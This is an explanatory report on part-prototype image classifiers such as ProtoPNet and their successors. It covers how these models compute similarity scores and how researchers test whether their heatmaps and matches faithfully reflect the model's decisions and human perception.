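# Prototype and part-based explanations as tools for human oversight of AI

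## How a part-prototype network decides and explains itself

A prototype explanation justifies a model's output by pointing to past examples, or parts of them, that resemble the new case by the model's own measure. If an image classifier labels a photograph "red-bellied woodpecker", for example, the explanation shows a picture of another red-bellied woodpecker with a rectangle round its head, and a number for how closely the head in the new photograph matches it. Researchers developed most of the method on CUB-200, a data set of about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. Prototypes have since spread to medical imaging, where Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, counted 486 studies that use them in some form, more than four fifths of them from 2024 or later.

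A person who oversees such a model may want its explanations for either of two jobs. A reviewer has little time and needs to understand a single prediction in order to accept or reject it, as when a radiologist decides whether to act on the model's verdict on one scan. An auditor can spend days studying the full set of prototypes to find faults in the model as a whole, such as a dependence on the text markers in X-ray images instead of signs of disease. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, make a matching distinction between local explanations, which cover a single prediction, and global explanations, which cover the whole model.

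Both jobs depend on faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Reviewing also carries a risk of over-reliance, because the explanation influences the reviewer. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong or when the reviewer's own judgement was better. Appropriate reliance means following the model when its judgement is better than the reviewer's and not when it is worse. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can cause over-reliance if its pictures make every output look well founded.

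### Prototypes and nearest neighbours

A neural network that classifies images first converts each image into vectors, which are lists of numbers, often a few hundred long. The space of these vectors is called the latent space, and the network measures distance there. Two photographs of the same bird in different poses can be far apart pixel by pixel but close together in latent space. Training shapes the space, so what counts as close depends on the task and the training data.

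The simplest way to explain a prediction by examples is to show the past images that lie closest to the new one in a trained classifier's latent space. This nearest-neighbour explanation always shows whole examples, and deleting the archive of past images would not change the classifier's predictions. Le and colleagues left this kind of retrieval out of their survey for a similar reason, since the stored images play no part in training the network.

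In this report, a prototype is a stored example, or part of one, that a model compares with new inputs to reach its output. A part-prototype network is an image classifier that decides by how closely regions of the image match stored image parts, so removing a prototype can change its predictions. The word has other meanings in machine learning, which causes some confusion. In few-shot learning, where a model has to recognise a new class from a handful of images, "prototype" usually means the average of those images' vectors. No single image corresponds to that average, so there is no definite image to show a reviewer.

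### From case-based reasoning to ProtoPNet

The idea comes from case-based reasoning, an older branch of artificial intelligence in which a program handles a new problem by finding similar solved ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built it into a neural network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. Their network compresses a handwritten digit of 784 pixels into a vector of 40 numbers, computes the squared distance from that vector to each of 15 prototype vectors, and derives the class from a weighted sum of the distances. To keep the prototypes near the data, one term in the training objective pulls every prototype towards at least one training image, and another pulls every training image towards at least one prototype. A second network, the decoder, turns each prototype vector back into an image that people can look at. On the standard test set, the network classified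 99.22% of digits correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar size that Li and colleagues trained for comparison.

The design's prototypes stood for whole images, and its decoder failed to draw realistic pictures when the data were natural photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) removed both limits with the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which almost all later work builds on or criticizes. ProtoPNet's prototypes stand for parts of images. It needs no decoder because each prototype coincides with a piece of a real training photograph, which can be displayed directly.

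Chen and colleagues described ProtoPNet's reasoning as transparent and as qualitatively similar to the way ornithologists and physicians explain hard cases. They argued that post hoc methods, which produce an explanation for a network after training, do not show how the network really reaches its decisions, whereas ProtoPNet's explanations "are actually used during classification". One can check that ProtoPNet uses its explanations this way by following the calculation, but the calculation alone cannot settle whether its reasoning resembles a human's, which is an empirical question.

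### The calculation

ProtoPNet begins with a standard convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Chen and colleagues used VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the convolutional part produces a feature map, a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. Each cell nominally corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

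The prototypes are vectors of the same length. Every class owns 10 of them, which makes 2,000 for the 200 species of CUB-200. The network computes the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 cell vectors, 98,000 distances for a single photograph, and converts each distance into a similarity score, the number that states how well an image region and a prototype match:

score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

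The logarithm is natural, and the small positive constant ε keeps the score finite when a region matches a prototype exactly. The score is high when the distance is small and falls towards zero as the distance grows.

For each prototype, the network then keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly that part is present somewhere in the photograph. This step discards the location of the match, so a head prototype counts the same whether its best match is at the top of the picture or the bottom. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

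Last, the network computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores for each species, using a separate set of weights for each one. This sum is the species' logit. The softmax function turns the 200 logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the species with the largest logit.

### A worked score

If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a score of log(1.01 / 0.0101), or about 4.6. A squared distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. A perfect match gives about 9.2, the maximum for this ε.

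A toy network distinguishes two species, A and B, using two prototypes for each. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other.

| Prototype | Squared distance at best match | Score | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of A | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Wing of A | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Head of B | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Wing of B | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
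| Sum | | | 7.0 | 3.1 |

Species A wins by 3.9 points, which the softmax converts to a probability of 98%. If prototypes of the rival species had a weight of −0.5 instead of 0, the totals would be about 5.5 for A and −0.4 for B. A would still win, but part of the evidence for A would be that the bird doesn't look much like B.

The logarithm gives very close matches much higher scores. One prototype at a squared distance of 0.001 adds 6.8 points, about as much as ten prototypes at a squared distance of 1 combined. A single near-perfect match can therefore determine the decision, so anyone reading the score sheet should check how much each prototype contributes before concluding that many parts agree.

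Later papers differ on whether the formula squares the distance. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, keep the square, and *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) also describes a squared distance. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, use the plain distance. At a distance of 0.1, the original formula gives a score of 4.6, while the version without the square gives 2.4. Hoffmann and colleagues call a score of 4 or more empirically very high, but the scale has no natural threshold for "similar", and such a score means little without the formula, the value of ε and the usual range of scores in the particular network.

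### Training and projection

ProtoPNet learns from species labels alone, without anyone marking heads or wings in the training photographs. Training has three stages, which developers can repeat.

The first stage of training adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, while the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The objective adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong answers. The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any region of a training image and any prototype of its class, averaged over the training set. Lowering it brings at least one region of each image close to a prototype of the right species. The separation cost is the negative of the same average, computed with the prototypes of all the other classes, so lowering it pushes the image's regions away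 from those prototypes. A prototype of plain sky would score highly on photographs of many species and raise the separation cost. Together, the two terms favour parts that are typical of one species and rare in others.

At the end of this stage, a prototype is a point in latent space that need not correspond to any photograph. The second stage, projection, replaces each learned prototype with the vector of the nearest training patch from the same class. Developers can then show that patch as the prototype's picture, because the two have the same vector. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* that a network without projection or an equivalent should not be called interpretable. The training patch nearest to an unprojected prototype can be arbitrarily far from it, so a picture of that patch may have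 little to do with what the network computes. They note that the developers of an earlier design, ProtoPFormer, skipped projection because accuracy fell after it. Ma and colleagues suspect that ProtoPFormer's learned prototypes were not close to any real patch before projection.

Projection moves the prototypes, so it can change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction survives if no prototype moves far relative to its distance from the image's regions, some further conditions hold, and the leading class is ahead by at least 2m·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) points. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much movement the theorem allows. With 10 prototypes per class, the required lead is at least about 14 points, compared with the 3.9-point lead in the toy example above. The theorem therefore covers only confident predictions,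 not the close calls where a reviewer would most want assurance. In practice, developers compare accuracy before and after projection.

The third stage trains only the weights of the last layer. It adjusts them to improve accuracy, with a penalty that pushes the weights between prototypes and classes other than their own towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid reasoning by elimination, in which the network assigns a bird to one species because it does not look like another. *This looks like what?*, a 2025 survey by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, describes the last-layer weights as strictly positive, but the original objective only discourages negative weights. An auditor can inspect the weights directly and count how many negative ones remain.

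On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNets came within 3.5 percentage points of the accuracy of the same networks without prototypes, and two of the six versions did better. The ResNet-34 version reached 79.2%, compared with 82.3% without prototypes. Combining three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, on a par with some of the best models of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes someone would have to inspect.

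### What the viewer sees

To help a reviewer interpret these numbers, the software turns them into pictures. It stretches the 7-by-7 grid of scores for one prototype to the size of the photograph, which produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay that is brightest where the match is best. For the prototype's own picture, Chen and colleagues draw the smallest rectangle that encloses all pixels in the top 5% of the heatmap. This threshold is relative to each heatmap, so the rule yields a rectangle even when the map has hardly any peak.

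For each prototype, a typical explanation then shows the new photograph and the training photograph side by side, each with a rectangle, along with the heatmap, the similarity score, the weight, and the product of score and weight. In the best-known illustration, a red-bellied woodpecker matches a prototypical head with a score of 6.499 and a prototypical wing with a score of 4.392. If ε is again 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012.

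A display of the evidence for the predicted species shows a reviewer at most 10 of the 2,000 prototypes, and published figures often show only two or three. The omission can matter because the softmax depends on the differences between class totals. In the toy example, species A had 7.0 points. If species B had scored 6.9, the probability of A would have been 52% instead of 98%, but the pictures for A would have looked the same. Showing every prototype is hardly a remedy. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) points out that an explanation of 2,000 prototypes can overwhelm a user. A reasonable compromise would be to show reviewers the runner-up beside the winner, with both totals.

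The display also doesn't show why two patches match. Two patches of yellow wing may be close together in latent space because of their colour, shape or texture, and as Elhadri and colleagues note, the score does not distinguish between these. A single rectangle may also contain an eye, a beak and some background. The viewer has to guess which of them counted, and people tend to guess whatever they expected to find.

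An auditor can go through all 2,000 prototypes, look up the training patches nearest to each, and read the weights that connect it to the classes. Chen and colleagues found that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same part of the same species. When the nearest patches come from a mixture of classes, the prototype usually represents background, and the developers can remove it automatically. This check is useful, but it would miss a patch of background that happens to occur with only one species.

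### Later designs

Much of the work since 2018 has tried to make explanations smaller. ProtoTree, which Nauta, van Bree and Seifert introduced in 2020, arranges about 200 prototypes, shared by all classes, in a binary tree. At each branching point, the best match between the image and one prototype determines how much weight goes to the right branch (part present) and how much to the left (part absent). After training, the tree can use hard yes-or-no decisions without losing accuracy, and a single prediction then takes about eight of them. The tree suits both reviewers and auditors unusually well, since a reviewer can follow the path and an auditor can print the whole tree. Its weakness is that a path may consist largely of absent parts. Rymarczyk and colleagues give the example of a bird classified as a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, though many other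 birds lack them too.

Rymarczyk and colleagues' own model, ProtoPool, returns to the weighted sum, but all classes share a pool of 202 prototypes, and the model learns during training which prototypes each class uses. It also subtracts a prototype's average score across the image from its highest score, so a prototype that matches the whole image weakly adds almost nothing. In one of their examples, the highest score is 6.10 and the average is 0.52. With a ResNet-34 network, ProtoPool classified 80.3% of CUB-200 test images correctly, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes.

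TesNet, by contrast, keeps all 2,000 prototypes. In *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) train the 10 prototype vectors of each class to be orthogonal (at right angles to one another), so that they do not all encode the same feature, and push the sets for different classes apart. TesNet replaces distance with an inner product, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way but also grows with the length of the patch vector. In Rymarczyk and colleagues' comparison, TesNet was the most accurate single ResNet-34 model, at 82.7%.

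Before PIP-Net learns any classes, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues train it to assign two altered versions of the same patch, for example with shifted colours, to the same prototype. They choose alterations that a person would regard as harmless, which brings a little human judgement into the training. Each prototype is an output channel of the network, illustrated with training patches, rather than a separately stored vector. The weights to the classes are non-negative and more than 99% of them are zero, which keeps the score sheet short. The model can also abstain when no relevant prototype is present. This is useful to a reviewer because a ProtoPNet always predicts some species, even for a photograph of a car.

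ProtoViT, from Ma and colleagues, applies the approach to vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. Each prototype consists of several sub-patches that can shift relative to one another within set limits, so a wing prototype can follow the wing as the bird changes pose. Together, the sub-patches outline the part more closely than one large rectangle would. Training also determines how many sub-patches each prototype has, and projection ties each sub-patch to a real training patch.

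These models measure similarity in different ways, so their scores are not comparable. A distance of 0.1 gives a score of 4.6 in ProtoPNet (with ε at 0.0001) and 0.90 in ProtoTree, whose scores cannot exceed 1. ProtoViT adds up cosine similarities, each between −1 and 1. A reviewer who switches from one system to another has to relearn what counts as a high score.

Other methods add prototypes to classifiers that were trained without them. EPIC extracts prototype-like patches from a set of real images, while *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) generates synthetic images instead. It rotates the classifier's latent space so that each channel responds, as far as possible, to a single visual feature, then steers an image generator towards pictures that activate one channel strongly and the others weakly. The rotation cancels out in the last layer, so the classifier's outputs stay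 identical. Because the method needs no real images, a hospital could examine a model without access to the patients' scans behind it. However, the viewer sees a synthetic picture rather than a past case, and identical outputs do not guarantee that the picture fairly represents what the channel responds to in real photographs.

Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype models from leading venues and found that publications rose until 2023 and then declined. They conclude that the models have not become a competitive alternative to post hoc explanation. In medicine, Le and colleagues found that prototype studies rose from 42 in 2023 to 129 in 2025, but many of these use prototypes to reduce the training data needed or to transfer a model from one hospital to another. Of the 101 papers they analysed closely, only 26 offer explicit explanations by parts or cases.

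### Three links from the picture to the decision

The explanation a reviewer reads, "this looks like that, so it is a woodpecker", depends on three steps: from a picture to a vector, from the closeness of two vectors to a resemblance, and from a score to a decision. A part-prototype network can be sound at one step and fail at another.

The highlighted region is a reliable guide to a prototype's vector if it contains what the vector encodes. Projection makes the prototype identical to the vector of a real patch, but it does not guarantee that this vector depends only on the pixels inside the rectangle. Le and colleagues warn that in deep networks, the vector for one cell also depends on a wide area around it. Experiments have shown that highlighted regions can mislead. An auditor who misses this may approve a prototype that seems to show a wing but actually responds to the branch next to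 it.

The model's similarity scores must also match human perception. Hoffmann and colleagues state the condition that two image patches should be similar for a ProtoPNet if and only if they look similar to a human. If the model matches patches that people find unlike, viewers will be baffled by the explanation or invent a resemblance to make sense of it. If people see a match that the model misses, they will wrongly expect it to treat the two cases alike. ProtoPNet's training objective does not account for human perception. It rewards any feature that separates the species in the training photographs, whether or not people can see it. Later experiments found both kinds of mismatch.

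Part-prototype networks have their best claim to transparency in the step from score to decision. ProtoPNet reaches its decision by adding up the numbers on the score sheet and nothing else. A nearest-neighbour explanation has no such link to the output, because the retrieved images play no part in producing it. Some newer prototype models weaken the link by adding a second route from image to prediction that bypasses the prototypes, so the score sheet accounts for only part of the result. Even in a pure ProtoPNet, the link holds only for the complete sheet of 2,000 scores and their weights, and a reviewer normally sees ten scores or fewer.

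## Checking that the highlighted region is what the model used

The display software draws the rectangle in a ProtoPNet explanation by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of scores, and the network does not use the rectangle in its calculation. Drawing it this way assumes that each cell depends only on the patch of photograph directly beneath it, but in a deep network a cell usually depends on far more of the photograph.

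### How much of the photograph a cell depends on

The receptive field of a cell is the set of pixels that can affect its vector, and it grows with depth. A convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters combines each position with its immediate neighbours, and the next layer combines those results with their neighbours. Pooling layers, which merge each 2 by 2 block of positions into one, speed up the growth because neighbouring positions then lie twice as far apart in the photograph.

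VGG-19, one of the networks that ProtoPNet can build on, has 16 convolutional layers in five blocks, with a pooling layer after each block. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid. Each convolution widens the receptive field by twice the current spacing between positions, and each pooling layer widens it by that spacing. In block 3, for example, the four convolutions add 32 pixels and the pooling layer adds 4, so the width grows from 16 to 52 pixels.

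| Block | Convolutions | Spacing in pixels | Width of receptive field after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 52 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 124 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 268 |

At the end, each cell's receptive field is 268 pixels wide, wider than the photograph, so the central cell can depend on all 50,176 pixels. A corner cell's field extends past the photograph's edges and covers only 150 by 150 pixels of it, or 45%. The average over the 49 cells is 70%. In the enlarged heatmap, however, each cell covers only 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the photograph.

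In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) found that VGG-19 has the smallest average receptive field of the networks used in earlier part-prototype papers, and that for most of the others the average is 100% of the image. They conclude that these models localise to the whole image rather than to parts of it.

They also object that the enlargement ignores how the network is built. Suppose a network swapped the rows and columns of its feature map before comparing it with the prototypes. ProtoPNet ignores where a match occurs, so every score and prediction would stay the same, but the heatmap would highlight a different part of the photograph. Smooth interpolation also spreads 49 numbers over 50,176 pixels, which gives non-experts the impression that someone has measured each pixel's importance.

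However, a receptive field only sets an outer limit on which pixels can affect the score. Many of the pixels inside it may have almost no influence, so measuring how badly the pictures mislead requires experiments.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) ran a deletion test on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They ranked the pixels of a photograph by their heatmap values, masked the highest-ranked ones in steps of 0.1% of the image, and recomputed the similarity score at the cell where the match was best. If the heatmap highlights the pixels the score depends on, the score falls quickly. They stopped at 2% of the image because a heavily masked photograph no longer resembles the training data, and the network may respond to it in odd ways.

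They compared the standard enlarged grid with two methods that trace the score back through the network's layers. SmoothGrad estimates how strongly a small change to each pixel would change the score, averaged over noisy copies of the photograph. Prototypical relevance propagation divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. The table gives the share of the original score that remained, averaged over all masking steps, for a ResNet-50 network on test photographs. Lower figures are better.

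| Model and data | Enlarged grid | SmoothGrad | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71% | 66% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 70.5% | 68% |
| ProtoTree, uncropped birds | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 90.5% | 84% | 71% |

For ProtoTree, masking the pixels highlighted by the standard heatmap barely affected the score. The gap is small for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because cropping makes the bird fill most of the frame, so even a poor heatmap tends to cover something relevant.

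Xu-Darme and colleagues then masked up to 10% of the image, using relevance propagation to choose the pixels. For ProtoPNet prototypes on ResNet-50, the average score fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the pixels were masked. With VGG-19 this took about 7%, even though VGG-19 has the smaller receptive field. So although the whole image can affect a score, masking a small, well-chosen fraction of the pixels is enough to remove most of it.

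A wrong picture can also make a sound model look faulty. CUB-200 includes an outline of the bird in every photograph, and Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of its highlighted pixels fell on the bird. In the standard pictures, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs appeared to show background. With relevance propagation, both figures were 0.5%. An auditor who trusted the standard pictures might have rejected the model because it seemed to recognise branches. The 5% criterion is lenient, though, because a prototype that depends mostly on the branch and slightly on the bird would pass. An imprecise picture can also hide a real fault, and Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which it hid a ProtoPNet's dependence on an irrelevant mark in the images, such as a watermark.

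### Changing everything else

If the box contains what the prototype responds to, changes outside it should not affect the prototype's score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark to test this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB-200 test photograph, they take the prototype with the highest score and draw its box, here around the top 10% of the heatmap. They then alter only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen by an algorithm to lower that prototype's score as much as possible.

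In a ProtoPNet on ResNet-34, the score fell by 23.7% on average. With the formula and ε from the earlier worked example, a fall of that size from 4.6 to 3.5 would mean that the squared distance had roughly tripled. On average, 13.5 additional prototypes of other species overtook the attacked one. The network's accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%.

The fall in the score is clearer evidence than the fall in accuracy. Accuracy would fall even if every box were perfect, because the pixels outside one prototype's box include parts of the bird that other prototypes legitimately match. The alterations are also a worst case: they show that pixels outside the box can change the score, but ordinary variation in the background may change it much less. Elhadri and colleagues add that the benchmark is a proxy and may not apply to comparisons between several models or ensembles.

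The effect depends heavily on the design. TesNet's score fell by only 3.4%, and the model stayed about as robust when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training terms. They attribute the robustness to its inner-product similarity. ProtoPNet's score fell by 7.0% with VGG-16, a smaller drop than with ResNet-34, which has a wider receptive field.

Carmichael and colleagues started with an image of random noise, restored the photograph's pixels in the order that a heatmap ranked them, and counted how many it took to recover the original similarity score. For a model built on VGG-19, they had to restore 92.9% of the pixels when the heatmap was the enlarged grid of similarity scores. With their own map, which gives each pixel the highest score of any cell whose receptive field includes it, they had to restore 43.4%.

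Relevance propagation, which did best on the deletion test, had mixed results on the restoration test. On a shortened ResNet-18 it needed 25.4% of the pixels, against 96.8% for the enlarged grid. On a shortened ResNet-50 it needed all of them, slightly more than the enlarged grid's 97.8%. The two tests can disagree because deletion shows whether the highlighted pixels are necessary for the score, while restoration shows whether they are sufficient. A heatmap that marks a few critical pixels on a bird's beak can do well on deletion but leave out the surroundings that the network needs to produce a high score.

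### Consistency and stability on annotated bird parts

CUB-200 also marks the position of 15 body parts, such as the eye, breast and leg, in each photograph. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) uses these marks to check whether a prototype stays on one part. The method centres a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the peak of the enlarged heatmap and records which parts lie inside it. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes for which the same part falls inside the box in at least 80% of the test photographs of the prototype's species. The stability score is the average percentage of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts before and after random noise is added.

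Across five underlying networks, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1 to 31.6 and its stability from 53.8 to 60.4. The low consistency means that most of its prototypes do not point to one bird part, despite the neat examples in published figures. TesNet scored considerably higher on consistency, at 46.8 to 63.1, and ProtoTree scored lower, at 10.0 to 21.5.

These scores are useful for finding bad explanations, but a high score does not show that an explanation is good. A box may land on the head every time while the model's score depends on the sky behind it. A low score may come from a problem with either the prototype or the heatmap. When Carmichael and colleagues replaced the enlarged grid with their own map on a VGG-16 model, consistency rose from 44.1 to 69.5 although the network had not changed. The same replacement on the shortened ResNet-50 lowered consistency from 53.5 to 47.9.

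### Repairs and their cost

The simplest fix is to redraw the highlighted region with relevance propagation, which works on a trained model and doesn't change its predictions, so accuracy stays the same. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that a single pass was about 1.4 times slower than SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies. When Carmichael and colleagues used the available code, it supported only ResNet networks. Elhadri and colleagues list another option, ProtoPFaith, which replaces the enlarged grid with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a total fairly among its contributors, here the pixels. Redrawing is the natural choice for a model already in use, but the new picture needs testing as much as the old one did.

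A more thorough repair is to restrict the receptive field by taking the feature map from an earlier layer or a shallower network. Carmichael and colleagues built PixPNet this way. On uncropped CUB-200 photographs, its accuracy was 75.3% when the average receptive field covered 9.7% of the image, 79.8% at 52.5%, and 81.8% at 100%. Guaranteeing that a prototype depends on a small region therefore appears to lower accuracy by around six percentage points, although the versions also use different underlying networks. Carmichael and colleagues say that every version localises to object parts, which is hard to accept for the most accurate one, since each cell of its feature map can depend on the entire photograph. Comparisons with older models also need some care, because they found that the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors used test-set accuracy to guide training, which can inflate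 the reported figures.

The third approach keeps the deep network and trains it to ignore what lies outside the highlighted region. Sacha and colleagues pass each training photograph through the network twice. The second time, they black out everything outside one prototype's highlighted region, and they penalise any difference between the two grids of scores. They also cover random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training photographs. The table shows the best variant for each model, with accuracy on unaltered photographs.

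| Model | Fall in score, standard | Fall in score, repaired | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |

The penalty adds about 40% to training time, and at the highest setting it reduced ProtoTree's accuracy to 72.4%. The random rectangles add almost no training time. On their own, they reduced the fall in ProtoPNet's score to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%, so they are probably the first thing to try when training a new model. ProtoPool hardly benefited from either method. Neither method changes the receptive field, so the result is only a tendency, which the developers have measured on one kind of alteration.

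Huang and colleagues also reported better explanations without a loss of accuracy. They train the final grid to match an early layer's pattern of similarities between positions, because early layers have small receptive fields and preserve the layout of the photograph. They also compute each species' total from its own prototypes only. On ResNet-34, the two changes together raised consistency from 52.9 to 70.6, stability from 66.3 to 72.1 and accuracy from 82.3% to 84.0%. These figures show that the boxes land on the same bird parts more reliably, but they do not measure whether the score depends on pixels outside the box.

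### A procedure for checking a model

An auditor with access to the model can combine these experiments into three tests.

1. Mask the highlighted region and recompute the prototype's similarity score. It should fall much further than it does after masking random regions of the same size.
2. Mask everything outside the highlighted region and recompute the score. It should stay close to its original value.
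3. Remove the prototype by setting its weights to zero and recompute the prediction. If the explanation presents the prototype as decisive, the prediction should change.

The first two tests check the link between the region and the prototype, and for both the auditor must choose what replaces the missing pixels. Grey, blur and noise can give different results, so it is best to try more than one and to distrust a verdict that depends on the choice. The auditor should also run the tests on a large random sample of cases, including wrong predictions, because a few examples can make almost any heatmap look good.

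The third test needs only the score sheet: the auditor removes a prototype's points and checks whether the prediction changes. In the toy network described earlier, species A beat species B by 7.0 points to 3.1. Without the head prototype, A keeps 2.4 points and loses. Without the wing prototype, A keeps 4.6 points and still wins, though its probability drops from 98% to 82%. Only the head was decisive, although a reviewer would have seen both prototypes side by side. An unchanged prediction is not necessarily a fault, since several prototypes may each be enough to support the same species. In that case, the auditor can remove all the displayed prototypes together.

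For models with a second route that bypasses the prototypes, Le and colleagues recommend switching off the whole prototype branch first. If the prediction stays the same, the prototypes did not determine it, and the explanation fails regardless of the other tests' results.

Few developers of medical models have run such tests. In their survey of November 2026, Le and colleagues closely analysed 101 papers, 26 of which give explicit explanations (20 by image parts and 6 by whole cases). Only four of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful. Gautam and colleagues replaced the pixels that the heatmap marked as unimportant in chest X-rays and checked the prototype's score, which is close to the second test above. The other three teams checked the model's prediction instead. Wei and colleagues removed the most important parts of three-dimensional brain scans, Djoumessi and colleagues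 kept only the patches most similar to the prototypes, and Nauta and colleagues added artefacts to images and switched prototypes off.

The remaining 22 papers show a few hand-picked images, report scores for the prototypes, or check whether heatmaps overlap with lesions that experts have marked. Overlap is limited evidence of what the model used, because a heatmap can cover a tumour while the model's score depends on tissue elsewhere. None of the four papers that tested faithfulness checked both the link from region to prototype and the link from prototype to prediction. Le and colleagues selected the 101 papers largely for their new methods, so the counts do not describe routine clinical use.

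## Checking that the model's similarity matches human similarity

Even when the display highlights the right pixels, its matches make sense to a reviewer only if they meet Hoffmann and colleagues' condition that a ProtoPNet rates two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a human.

### Why an explanation needs both directions

The first direction fails when the network matches patches that look different to people, such as one bird's head and another bird's stomach. A careful reviewer may then reject a correct prediction.

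The network can also miss a resemblance that people see. An auditor who approves a red-crown prototype will assume that it covers all similar crowns, but the network may give one of them a score near zero because of a difference that nobody can see. This failure is harder to notice because the display lists only the best matches, which leaves out the lookalikes that the network missed.

Hoffmann and colleagues derive the condition from a definition of interpretability. They call a system interpretable if it describes its decisions simply, in terms the user understands, and if the description matches its internal reasoning. People can explain a judgement to each other by pointing at two pictures because they find the parts similar for the same reasons. If a ProtoPNet rates parts as similar for different reasons than the viewer would, the viewer would have to interpret its latent vectors, which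 are no more readable than those of any other deep network.

A network and a person can agree about which photographs are similar but have different reasons. Suppose that every red bird in a data set has a curved beak. A network that measures beaks and a person who looks at colour will agree on every pair of photographs in the set, but they will disagree when a red bird has a straight beak. Agreement about pairs is therefore only indirect evidence of shared reasons, and it is stronger when the pairs are varied.

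The condition is also all-or-nothing, whereas similarity scores and human impressions vary by degree. In practice, researchers measure either the correlation between the two or the share of the network's matches that people accept. Hoffmann and colleagues used specially altered images to show that the condition can fail in both directions, but this doesn't show how often matches on ordinary photographs look wrong to people.

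### Similarity ratings in HIVE

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE*, a framework for evaluating visual explanations with people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated how similar a prototype was to its matched region, from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). Each study had 50 participants, and the photographs came from CUB-200. According to the supplementary material, the display left out the similarity scores and showed ProtoPNet's pairs in random order, so that neither the scores nor the order would influence the ratings. However, in one screenshot from the 2021 version, participants are told that the pairs run from high to low similarity. If participants saw that screen, it probably pushed their ratings towards the model's.

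For ProtoTree, the correlation between the ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. ProtoPNet's scores cannot be compared across photographs, so Kim and colleagues compared rankings instead. The rank correlation was −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in another, neither statistically significant (p = 0.49 and p = 0.12). Kim and colleagues concluded that the model's similarity differs from human similarity.

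The minus signs probably indicate agreement between people and the network. Kim and colleagues write that they found no significant negative correlation, which supports their conclusion only if a negative value would have meant agreement. Neither the paper nor the supplement explains why it would. The most likely reason is that they ranked the model's matches from 1 for the best, while a high human rating meant high similarity. Under perfect agreement, the ratings would then fall as the rank numbers rise, and the correlation would be −1. On this reading, −0.52 suggests moderate agreement.

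The two p-values are consistent with samples of only ten points, presumably one for each rank among a species' ten prototypes. With ten points, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed real agreement. HIVE's evidence for a gap is therefore weak for ProtoPNet, but stronger for ProtoTree, whose correlation was close to zero.

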